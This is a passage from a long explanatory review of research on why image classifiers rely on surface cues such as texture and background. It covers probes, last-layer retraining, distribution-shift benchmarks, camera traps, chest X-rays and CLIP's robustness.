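For example, suppose a model based on colour takes 500 bits to describe and one based on shape takes 5,000, and shape predicts every label. If colour is right 90% of the time, the colour model needs another 0.47 bits per label, so the shape model gives the shorter total description after about 9,600 images. If colour is right 99% of the time, the colour model needs only 0.08 bits per label, and it takes about 56,000 images for the shape model to give the shorter description.

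Marty and colleagues estimated $L$ for a real feature by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative, then adding up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the feature. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples, which comes close to defining simplicity by the behaviour it is meant to explain. The theory is still testable, because they measured each feature separately and then predicted which one a network would use when several were present.

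The predictions were tested on handwritten digits with two added cues: a colour that often matched the label and a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. With more training images, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape, as predicted. In another set of experiments, the watermark was more predictive than the digit but harder to learn, because the network had to memorise the patterns. More data then moved networks from the digit to the watermark, even though the watermark would be useless on images from a new source. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually rather than at a single point.

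More data should therefore help only if the core feature is the better predictor in the training distribution. In the example of ships and horses, the core feature was shape, and it was not the better predictor.

Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a linear feature that was 95% predictive, although the slab features were perfectly predictive. If the compression account is right, the networks should switch to the slabs given enough data, because the number of exceptions to memorise grows with the training set. If gradient starvation is the main obstacle, they might keep using the linear feature even with much larger training sets, because they can reach a low loss by memorising the exceptions. Repeating the experiment with increasingly large training sets would help to distinguish the two explanations.

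Marty and colleagues' evidence comes from artificial images with cleanly separable cues, whereas the cues in photographs overlap and are mostly imperfect. They suggest that pretraining on varied images makes complex features easier to learn, so that a network can switch to them with less labelled data. That might be one reason SigLIP and DINOv2 score highly on configural shape.

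## Features that networks learn but do not use

Jo and Bengio's strongest claim is that networks learn surface statistics *instead of* more abstract features. Researchers cannot test this from wrong answers alone, as the example of ships and horses showed, so they have to examine what a network represents separately from how its output layer uses it.

### Linear probes

All the layers before the last one turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z(x)$, the image's features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. The last layer then computes the score of each class $c$ as a weighted sum:

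$$\text{score}_c(x)=w_c\cdot z(x)+b_c$$

A property of the image can be present in $z(x)$ but have little influence on the prediction if the corresponding weights in $w_c$ are small.

A linear probe tests whether a network's features contain a property, such as an object's shape. The researcher freezes the network, records its features $z(x)$ for a set of labelled images, and fits a new weighted sum of them to predict the property. If the probe is accurate on new images, the property is linearly decodable. Because the probe can only add up features, the network must have done most of the processing needed to extract the property.

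Even random filters preserve a good deal of information about an image. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew large letters made up of small copies of another letter and fed them to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, while its weights were still random. Probes on its last convolutional layer identified the large letter more than 60% of the time, and did the same for the small letter, compared with 4.3% by guessing. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of learning only if it is clearly higher than the accuracy of the same probe on a baseline network, either untrained or trained for something else.

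### Birds on the wrong background

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training pictures the background matches the bird, with 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Only 184 pictures show landbirds on water, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. A rule based only on the background would therefore classify 95% of the training pictures correctly but get every mismatched one wrong.

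In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50s, pretrained on ImageNet, on several versions of this dataset. They tested each network on the usual images and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group that the network classified least accurately.

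| Training pictures | Birds on backgrounds | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background fits in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background fits in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background fits in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without conflicting pictures and did badly on them in the test. On a grey background, it recognised the birds almost as well as the network with balanced training. It did so with its original output layer, so it was already using features of the bird, but the background had outweighed them. The scores fit this explanation, since a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The model of ships and horses added up shape and texture in much the same way.

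The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned from these pictures that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on the usual pictures was still only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained with 95% correlation. This complicates the usual reading of the benchmark, because some errors on conflicting pictures may arise from distracting or unfamiliar backgrounds.

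Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on whole pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. These networks evidently have no fixed bias towards backgrounds over objects.

### Refitting the last layer

If the bird features are already there, a new output layer should be enough to correct most of the errors. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting:

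1. Train the whole network by ERM on the unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from every group, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of these images.

In the example of ships and horses, texture would match the correct class in half of the balanced pictures. The odds in its favour would be 1 to 1, so its weight would be $\ln 1=0$. Shape would keep its weight of 2.20 and would alone determine every answer, although the features themselves had not changed.

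For Waterbirds, the researchers refitted the layer on about 500 images, far fewer than the 2,048 features. To prevent overfitting, they added a penalty that pushes many weights to zero and averaged ten fits. They compared the method with Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training image.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, refitted | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, refitted |
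|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (text) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs used in the gradient starvation experiment. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" suggest that two sentences contradict each other, and in CivilComments, mentions of a social group are correlated with the label "toxic". On every dataset, the refitted networks either came within three points of Group DRO or did slightly better. Their average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading cue helps.

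The network could not have learned its features from the balanced images, because retraining every layer from scratch on them gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6% on Waterbirds. The choice of data for the refit still matters. When the refit used a balanced subset of the original training data, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, well below the results with held-out data.

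Methods like Group DRO seem to owe their advantage over ERM almost entirely to better weights in the last layer, rather than to better features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared the features by refitting the last layer of networks trained with each method. In its Waterbirds runs, refitting raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. The paper repeated the comparison on other datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, with any group-based methods that the available labels allowed. After the refit, none of these methods beat ERM by more than one or two points.

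### Where the features come from

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the features may not come from the biased waterbird training set. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the refit.

| Training of the frozen layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
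| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the result comes from pretraining on ImageNet. A network trained only on Waterbirds, from random weights, had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and refitting raised it to 53.9%, little better than chance. The dataset's small size is a likely reason. Izmailov and colleagues found an even clearer case in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same kinds of bird. Its accuracy after refitting was 94.0% without any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

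On CelebA, the refit raised accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% without any help from ImageNet, which shows that a network can learn a core feature and then give it too little weight. The result is less informative about datasets in which the surface cue is sufficient by itself, because ERM could not have done well on CelebA by using sex alone. Only about a quarter of the women in the training pictures are blond, so the best guess from a person's sex is "not blond" for everyone, which is right 85% of the time. To reach an average of 95%, the network had to learn something about hair.

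Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, studied a harder change, in which the test images come from a domain missing from the training data, such as another visual style. They trained a ResNet-50 by ERM on the other domains, froze its features and refitted the last layer on data that included labelled examples from the test domain. They call this cheating, because nobody would have those examples in practice. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It usually came close to that of a network with every layer trained on the test domain, though a gap of about 5 points remained on a few domains. The same refit did not reliably work with features from pretraining alone, so here the network had learned something from ERM on the training domains that it had not learned from ImageNet.

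Neither study shows that the features are abstract. A core feature can be as simple as hair colour, and a network might tell a duck from a sparrow by plumage. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that features can be sufficient for a task without being semantically meaningful. To test Jo and Bengio's contrast between surface and abstraction, researchers have to look for a specific feature that is more than a surface statistic, and shape is the obvious candidate.

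### Shape information in networks that prefer texture

*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many of a network's features respond to shape and how many to texture. The researchers repainted each photograph with five textures, then paired images that shared either a shape (the same photograph in two textures) or a texture (two photographs in the same texture). For each feature, they computed the correlation between its values on the two images across pairs of each kind. The correlation is 1 if the values always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. A feature that responds only to shape should have a high correlation for same-shape pairs and a low one for same-texture pairs. The researchers added up the correlations for each cue and used the totals to divide the 2,048 features among shape, texture and everything else.

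| Network | Shape features | Texture features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 276 | 841 |

By this count, an ordinary ResNet-50 has 349 features for shape, about half as many as for texture. The BagNet cannot detect any arrangement wider than nine pixels but still has 276 "shape" features, presumably because repainting preserves many short pieces of edge. The absolute numbers therefore mean little, and most of the ResNet-50's 349 features need not represent anything like a whole outline. The differences between networks are in the expected direction, though, since the ResNet-50 has more shape features than the BagNet, and the network trained on stylised images has many more still.

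Islam and colleagues also trained a small network to draw an object's silhouette from the frozen features. In one example, a network trained on stylised images correctly classified a bird, but the small network could recover only part of the bird's silhouette. A network can apparently classify an object correctly without representing its whole shape.

A follow-up, *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023), applied the same measure to a much larger pool of models. Shape took up 18–27% of the features and texture 21–32%, and models with more of one had less of the other (a correlation of −0.91). Some of this trade-off is arithmetic, because the shares have to add up to 100% and the share for everything else hardly varied.

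Probes also find shape in networks with a texture bias. Hermann and Lampinen cite an earlier experiment in which shape was easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet. Retraining only the last layer can still leave such a network classifying mostly by texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture is useless for classification. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training all the layers on the same images gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer closed only about a fifth of the gap, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%.

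This effect is much smaller than the one on Waterbirds, which limits how much can be attributed to the last layer. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs contains some information about shape that its answers don't reflect, but it differs from a network that classifies by shape mostly in its earlier layers.

### Detectors for curves, car parts and concepts

Another way to look for abstract features is to examine a network's internal units, each of which applies one filter across the image. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, that respond to curves of a particular orientation. They then traced the weights between layers and found, for example, that a unit that detects cars has positive weights for windows in the upper part of its filter and for wheels in the lower part. Local texture statistics cannot capture this arrangement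 of parts.

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found a unit in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These images have almost no surface statistics in common, so the unit is strong evidence that networks can represent something more abstract.

Such findings show that a representation exists, and the traced weights show how the network computes it, but researchers have to interfere with a unit to find out how much it contributes to the final answer. In 2020, David Bau and colleagues did this by switching off units in a network that recognises scenes. When they switched off the few units that mattered most for one class, such as ski resorts, the network became much worse at recognising that class, while its accuracy on the others barely changed. Many of the important units detected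 recognisable things, such as snow. It is debatable whether snow is a core feature of a ski resort or a surface cue, so researchers can know what a unit detects and that it affects the answer without knowing which kind of feature it represents.

Abstract units do not prevent superficial errors either. Goh and colleagues stuck a label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. If a model can recognise a concept from a written word, that word can also cause it to misclassify an image.

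### Features that are suppressed or never learned

Training can make a useful feature harder to decode. Hermann and Lampinen generated images whose shape, texture and colour could be varied independently, then made two of the three predict the label perfectly. After training, one of the two was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. Probes on an untrained network gave the same order. The feature that was harder to decode was sometimes less decodable than before training, even though it predicted every label. The networks favoured shape over texture on these images, so a preference for texture is not a general property of convolutional networks.

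Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit using Shah's images of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. This time they trained a ResNet-20 from random weights and varied how often the digit matched the label. When it matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, a probe could tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. When it matched in every image, the probe did no better than a control network, which was trained on digits alone and had its last layer refitted on the combined images. The control's worst-group accuracy was 61.4%. The network trained with a perfectly predictive digit had apparently learned no more about cars and trucks than one trained only on digits.

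Whether a network learns the harder cue seems to depend on whether the training data contain exceptions to the simple one. If the simple cue fails in 1% of images, the network can still lower its loss by learning the harder cue, but it has very little loss left to reduce if the simple cue never fails. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks likewise learned the XOR rule when there were enough exceptions to the shortcut. Waterbirds networks didn't need exceptions because they had already learned the features from ImageNet.

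A network can learn a less complex core feature even when a shortcut predicts the label perfectly. When both halves of the image were handwritten digits and the top half was perfectly predictive, a probe for the core feature reached 99% accuracy, compared with about 92% for the control. Jo and Bengio's strongest claim is therefore true of some networks on some data, mostly artificial, but not of networks trained by ERM in general.

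### What the balanced data contribute

The refit needs a set of images in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. In 2023, Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that the refit could improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) withdrew much of that claim in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. The refit did not improve on ERM when the held-out images had the same mixture of groups as the training images, but it helped when the mixture was better balanced.

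Some versions of the method balance the groups without using group labels. For instance, blond men make up about 1% of CelebA and 7% of its blond people. Giving blond and non-blond people equal weight is enough to raise the share of blond men to about 3%. Hill and colleagues attribute the success of two such methods mainly to this indirect balancing. Their finding agrees with the theory of ERM, because a last layer fitted to the same distribution can still lower its average loss by relying on the background.

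The refitted layer is a linear classifier, so it can also have the preference for large features seen earlier in the example with two features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, put this preference in a general form. Among the linear classifiers that fit every training example, gradient descent favours the one that minimises

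$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. Dividing by $\lambda_k$ makes faint features expensive to use, so a probe may miss one that is present, and a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one.

Whitening removes this preference by making the features uncorrelated and equal in variance. Holstege and colleagues simulated a spurious feature that was five times as large as the core feature and predicted the correct label in 90% of examples, along with many noise features. A model fitted in the ordinary way relied heavily on the spurious feature. After whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks of spurious correlations,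 without group labels or knowledge of the spurious feature. This supports the finding that networks often learn useful features, and suggests that balanced data are not the only way to get networks to use them.

Results on more realistic data are less encouraging. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting to medical images and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but left the networks susceptible to spurious correlations. On the chest X-rays, Izmailov and colleagues found that refitting the last layer often brought little improvement, and they think the original layer may already have weighted the features correctly.

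## Accuracy on images from other sources

Networks often learn useful features but give too much weight to surface cues. Most of the evidence for this comes from images that researchers pasted together, filtered or selected. How much this reliance on surface cues matters in practice depends on how accurate networks are on ordinary images from other sources.

### ImageNet collected a second time

The smallest change of source is to collect the same dataset again. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for photos from a similar period and paid online workers to select those that showed the right object. They kept 10,000 photos, now known as ImageNet-V2.

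Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Model | Original ImageNet test | ImageNet-V2 | Loss in points | Loss on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
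| PNASNet, the best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

The probit scale stretches the two ends of the range, where each further point is harder to gain. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, every model in the table scores about a third of a unit lower on the new pictures. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10, where accuracy falls by 12.5 points for a classical method and 2.9 for the best network, but by 0.45 for both on the probit scale.

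One explanation for the losses is that researchers had tuned their models to the original test images over a decade of competition. Later models should then have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. In fact they gained slightly more. Recht and colleagues summarise the ImageNet results with the formula

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2$$

so a model that improves from 70% to 80% on the original test improves from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new one.

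They think the new pictures are simply harder, and they give a small model of how this could produce such regular losses. Suppose that model $j$ has skill $s_j$ and classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy on the probit scale is

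$$\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

A second test set with a higher $\mu$ and the same $\sigma$ then lowers every model's score by the same amount.

The workers' choices had a large effect on the test's difficulty. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. In ImageNet-V2 the average is 0.73, close to the original's 0.71. When the researchers chose the most frequently selected images, with an average of 0.93, models' accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. All these images came from Flickr and had correct labels, yet accuracy varied by 14 points with the method of selection.

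The match at 0.73 was also less exact than it looks. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so the measured frequencies are noisy, and some pictures reached the target by luck. Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this in 2020 and estimated that about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The true loss of accuracy on a second collection of ImageNet may therefore be small. CIFAR-10 still shows some sign of narrow generalisation, because Recht and colleagues found that the new images hardest for the models did not significantly lower people's average accuracy.

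### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern across many other changes of source. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested them on held-out images from the training distribution and on images from a different one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit axes. For most pairs of distributions, the points lay close to a straight line, and accuracy was lower on the new source. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNet-V2, 99.0% on foggy CIFAR-10 images and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years.

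Changing a model's design, settings, training length or number of training images moved the model along the line but not off it. Even classical methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by the training images most similar to it, lay on the same line as deep networks.

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on the new source exceeds what the line predicts. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet test, so the formula above predicts 66.7% on ImageNet-V2. It scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. A model that scored 78.3% on both tests would have an effective robustness of 11.6 points.

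These lines are evidence against the idea that networks improved simply by memorising surface cues peculiar to one collection, since those gains would have disappeared on new pictures. However, the lines are not evidence that networks learn abstract concepts. The recollected test sets came from the same kinds of source as the originals, so they probably share many surface statistics with them. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also follow the lines, and few people would say that they learn abstract concepts.

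Miller and colleagues also proved that a line appears in a simple case, and the proof suggests when to expect exceptions. Two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, have centres at $y\mu$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, with a spread of $\sigma$ in every direction. In the new source the centres move to $y(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, accuracies $a$ on the old source and $a'$ on the new one satisfy

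$$\Phi^{-1}(a')=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero, which leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. But if the new source weakens a cue that some models use, $\Delta$ is no longer random with respect to their weights, and those models fall below the line.

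Miller and colleagues found several exceptions:

- *Tumours in tissue from a new hospital.* Networks with 95% accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals had anything from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue from another. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the samples.
- *Random noise on CIFAR-10.* The line accounted for only 44% of the variation. It accounted for 93% when the noise had the same covariance between pixels as CIFAR-10 images.
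- *Animals photographed by automatic cameras.* Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and the second group followed theirs only loosely (54% of the variation).

The result for noise is directly relevant to Jo and Bengio's hypothesis because noise with matched covariance has the same average spectrum as the images, while ordinary noise is much stronger than the images at high frequencies. Models with the same test accuracy therefore respond very differently when the spectrum changes, and a standard test score cannot distinguish the models that depend on the spectrum from those that don't.

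Filtering experiments also predict little about a model's accuracy on new photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that models robust to artificial changes were often little or no more robust to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

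### Animals at new camera sites

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera records the same bushes and rocks every day, and each site has its own mix of species, so the background helps predict the animal.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures, labelled with 15 kinds of animal, from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained an Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on pictures that ten of the cameras had taken on even days. They then tested it on pictures that the same cameras had taken on odd days, and on pictures from nine other cameras. The table gives the network's error rate on pictures that contained an animal.

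| Pictures | Familiar sites | New sites | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 |

The error more than doubled at new sites, although the overall mixture of species was similar in both test sets. Cropping away most of the background halved the difference in error between old and new sites, as one would expect if the network relied on the background. But cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a dark picture. The error on cropped pictures still more than doubled at new sites, which suggests that lighting, viewing angle or the remaining background also mattered.

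Detecting animals transferred to new sites better than identifying them did. A network trained to draw boxes around animals had an average precision of about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones. The difference almost disappeared when the network used the most confident box from each burst of pictures.

Beery and colleagues found that training on all the pictures from the training sites, rather than a quarter of them, raised accuracy on cropped images of animals at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. They estimated that a network needs about 20 times as many examples of a species to reach a given error rate at new sites as at familiar ones. The theory of ERM predicts this if the background is a useful cue at the training sites.

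The losses can be worse when the new site is in another region, where the animals may also differ. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) describes some of these failures as catastrophic and recommends combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of local pictures. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the American pictures with others from the African savanna to study changes of region.

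### Pneumonia at new hospitals

A study of chest X-rays comes close to isolating the effect of one cue, which the camera-trap experiment cannot do. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. Radiologists had reported possible pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a group of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network that recognised Mount Sinai's X-rays could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well without using any information from the lungs.

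The researchers trained a DenseNet on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

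The network's AUC fell from 0.931 on the mixed test set to 0.815 in Indiana, but it did no worse in Indiana than within either of the hospitals it had trained on. The score of 0.931 was misleadingly high because the network could raise its score on the mixed test set by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A second network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most parts of an image were enough on their own, perhaps because the hospitals differed in equipment or image compression.

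To test whether the network would use this cue, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had the same total number of pneumonia cases, divided differently between the hospitals.

| Share with pneumonia, Mount Sinai | Share with pneumonia, NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
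| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on images from familiar and new hospitals. As the hospital became more predictive, the network scored better on its own test set, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. This is some of the clearest evidence from real images that a network will use an incidental cue if the cue lowers its training error. The size of the harm to diagnosis in Indiana is less certain. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the uncertainty ranges of the two scores there, 0.732 and 0.641, overlap.

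Good accuracy on images from new sources does not prove that a network has learned to recognise the disease, because some incidental cues would be present at other hospitals too. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network could learn to detect the tube, and it might then do well at every hospital but be useless for finding untreated patients.

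Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same problem in networks for diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays. The networks were highly accurate on X-rays from the sources they had trained on but performed poorly on those from other sources. The researchers attributed this to cues such as the X-ray machine and the position of the patient.

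### Sketches, renditions and household objects

Researchers have also built test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but depart much further from its photographs:

- ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, introduced, contains sketch-like pictures of all 1,000 classes, about as many as the original test set.
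- ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 classes, such as cartoons of lighthouses. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected it from the web and had workers check the labels. They left out classes that differ only subtly, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so most mistakes on it are glaring ones.
- ObjectNet consists of 50,000 photographs of everyday objects in 313 categories, some of which are also in ImageNet. Andrei Barbu and colleagues had people photograph things in their homes from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

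Accuracy fell several times further on these sets than on ImageNet-V2. AlexNet scores about 56% on ImageNet, but *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) lists two versions that scored only 10% and 12% on ImageNet-Sketch. Training on stylised images, which makes texture a useless cue, raised the score to no more than 18%. So reliance on texture explains at most part of the failure on sketches.

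Barbu and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the dataset because many of the photographs show several objects, so a model may name a different one from the one in the label. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that models did 20–30% better when they received only the object itself. As with the camera traps, cropping removes both a misleading background and the ambiguity about which object to name, so the improvement does not show which caused the errors.

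### CLIP and the training data

In 2021 the drops in accuracy on these test sets shrank abruptly with CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures from the web so that the features of each picture would match those of its caption. To classify a new picture, a user writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on labelled pictures from the dataset it is tested on.

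Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet that had the same ImageNet accuracy:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |

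ImageNet-R and ObjectNet have fewer classes than ImageNet, so comparing the two models is more informative than comparing with the first row. Across seven test sets of this kind, zero-shot CLIP models reduced the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and on the new source by up to 75%.

Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model cannot exploit cues that hold only in ImageNet, because it has not trained on ImageNet. *Accuracy on the Line* offers evidence for this. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lost less accuracy on the recollected CIFAR-10 images than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. They still lost some, so part of the CIFAR-10 networks' loss must come from harder pictures. The argument covers only cues peculiar to one dataset, and a zero-shot model can still learn any surface cues that are common on the web.

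In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) asked whether CLIP's robustness came from the captions, the training objective, the amount of data or the kind of pictures. They trained CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet pictures with their original text from the web. These models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so captions and the training objective are not enough to produce the robustness. Changing the pictures to YFCC, a varied collection from Flickr, affected robustness substantially. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution matters most and that the other factors have little or no effect.

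According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), further training on ImageNet makes CLIP models less robust than they were in zero-shot use, but they remain clearly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

### Removing near-copies and then whole styles

If the training data explain CLIP's robustness, it may simply be because web collections contain many sketches and cartoons. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R may therefore not be new sources for CLIP. LAION-400M, a public collection of the same kind as CLIP's training set, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

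Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this explanation by removing the closest matches and training CLIP again:

1. Remove duplicates within LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million images, and add ImageNet's training pictures.
2. For each test image, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, using the features of another CLIP model to measure similarity.
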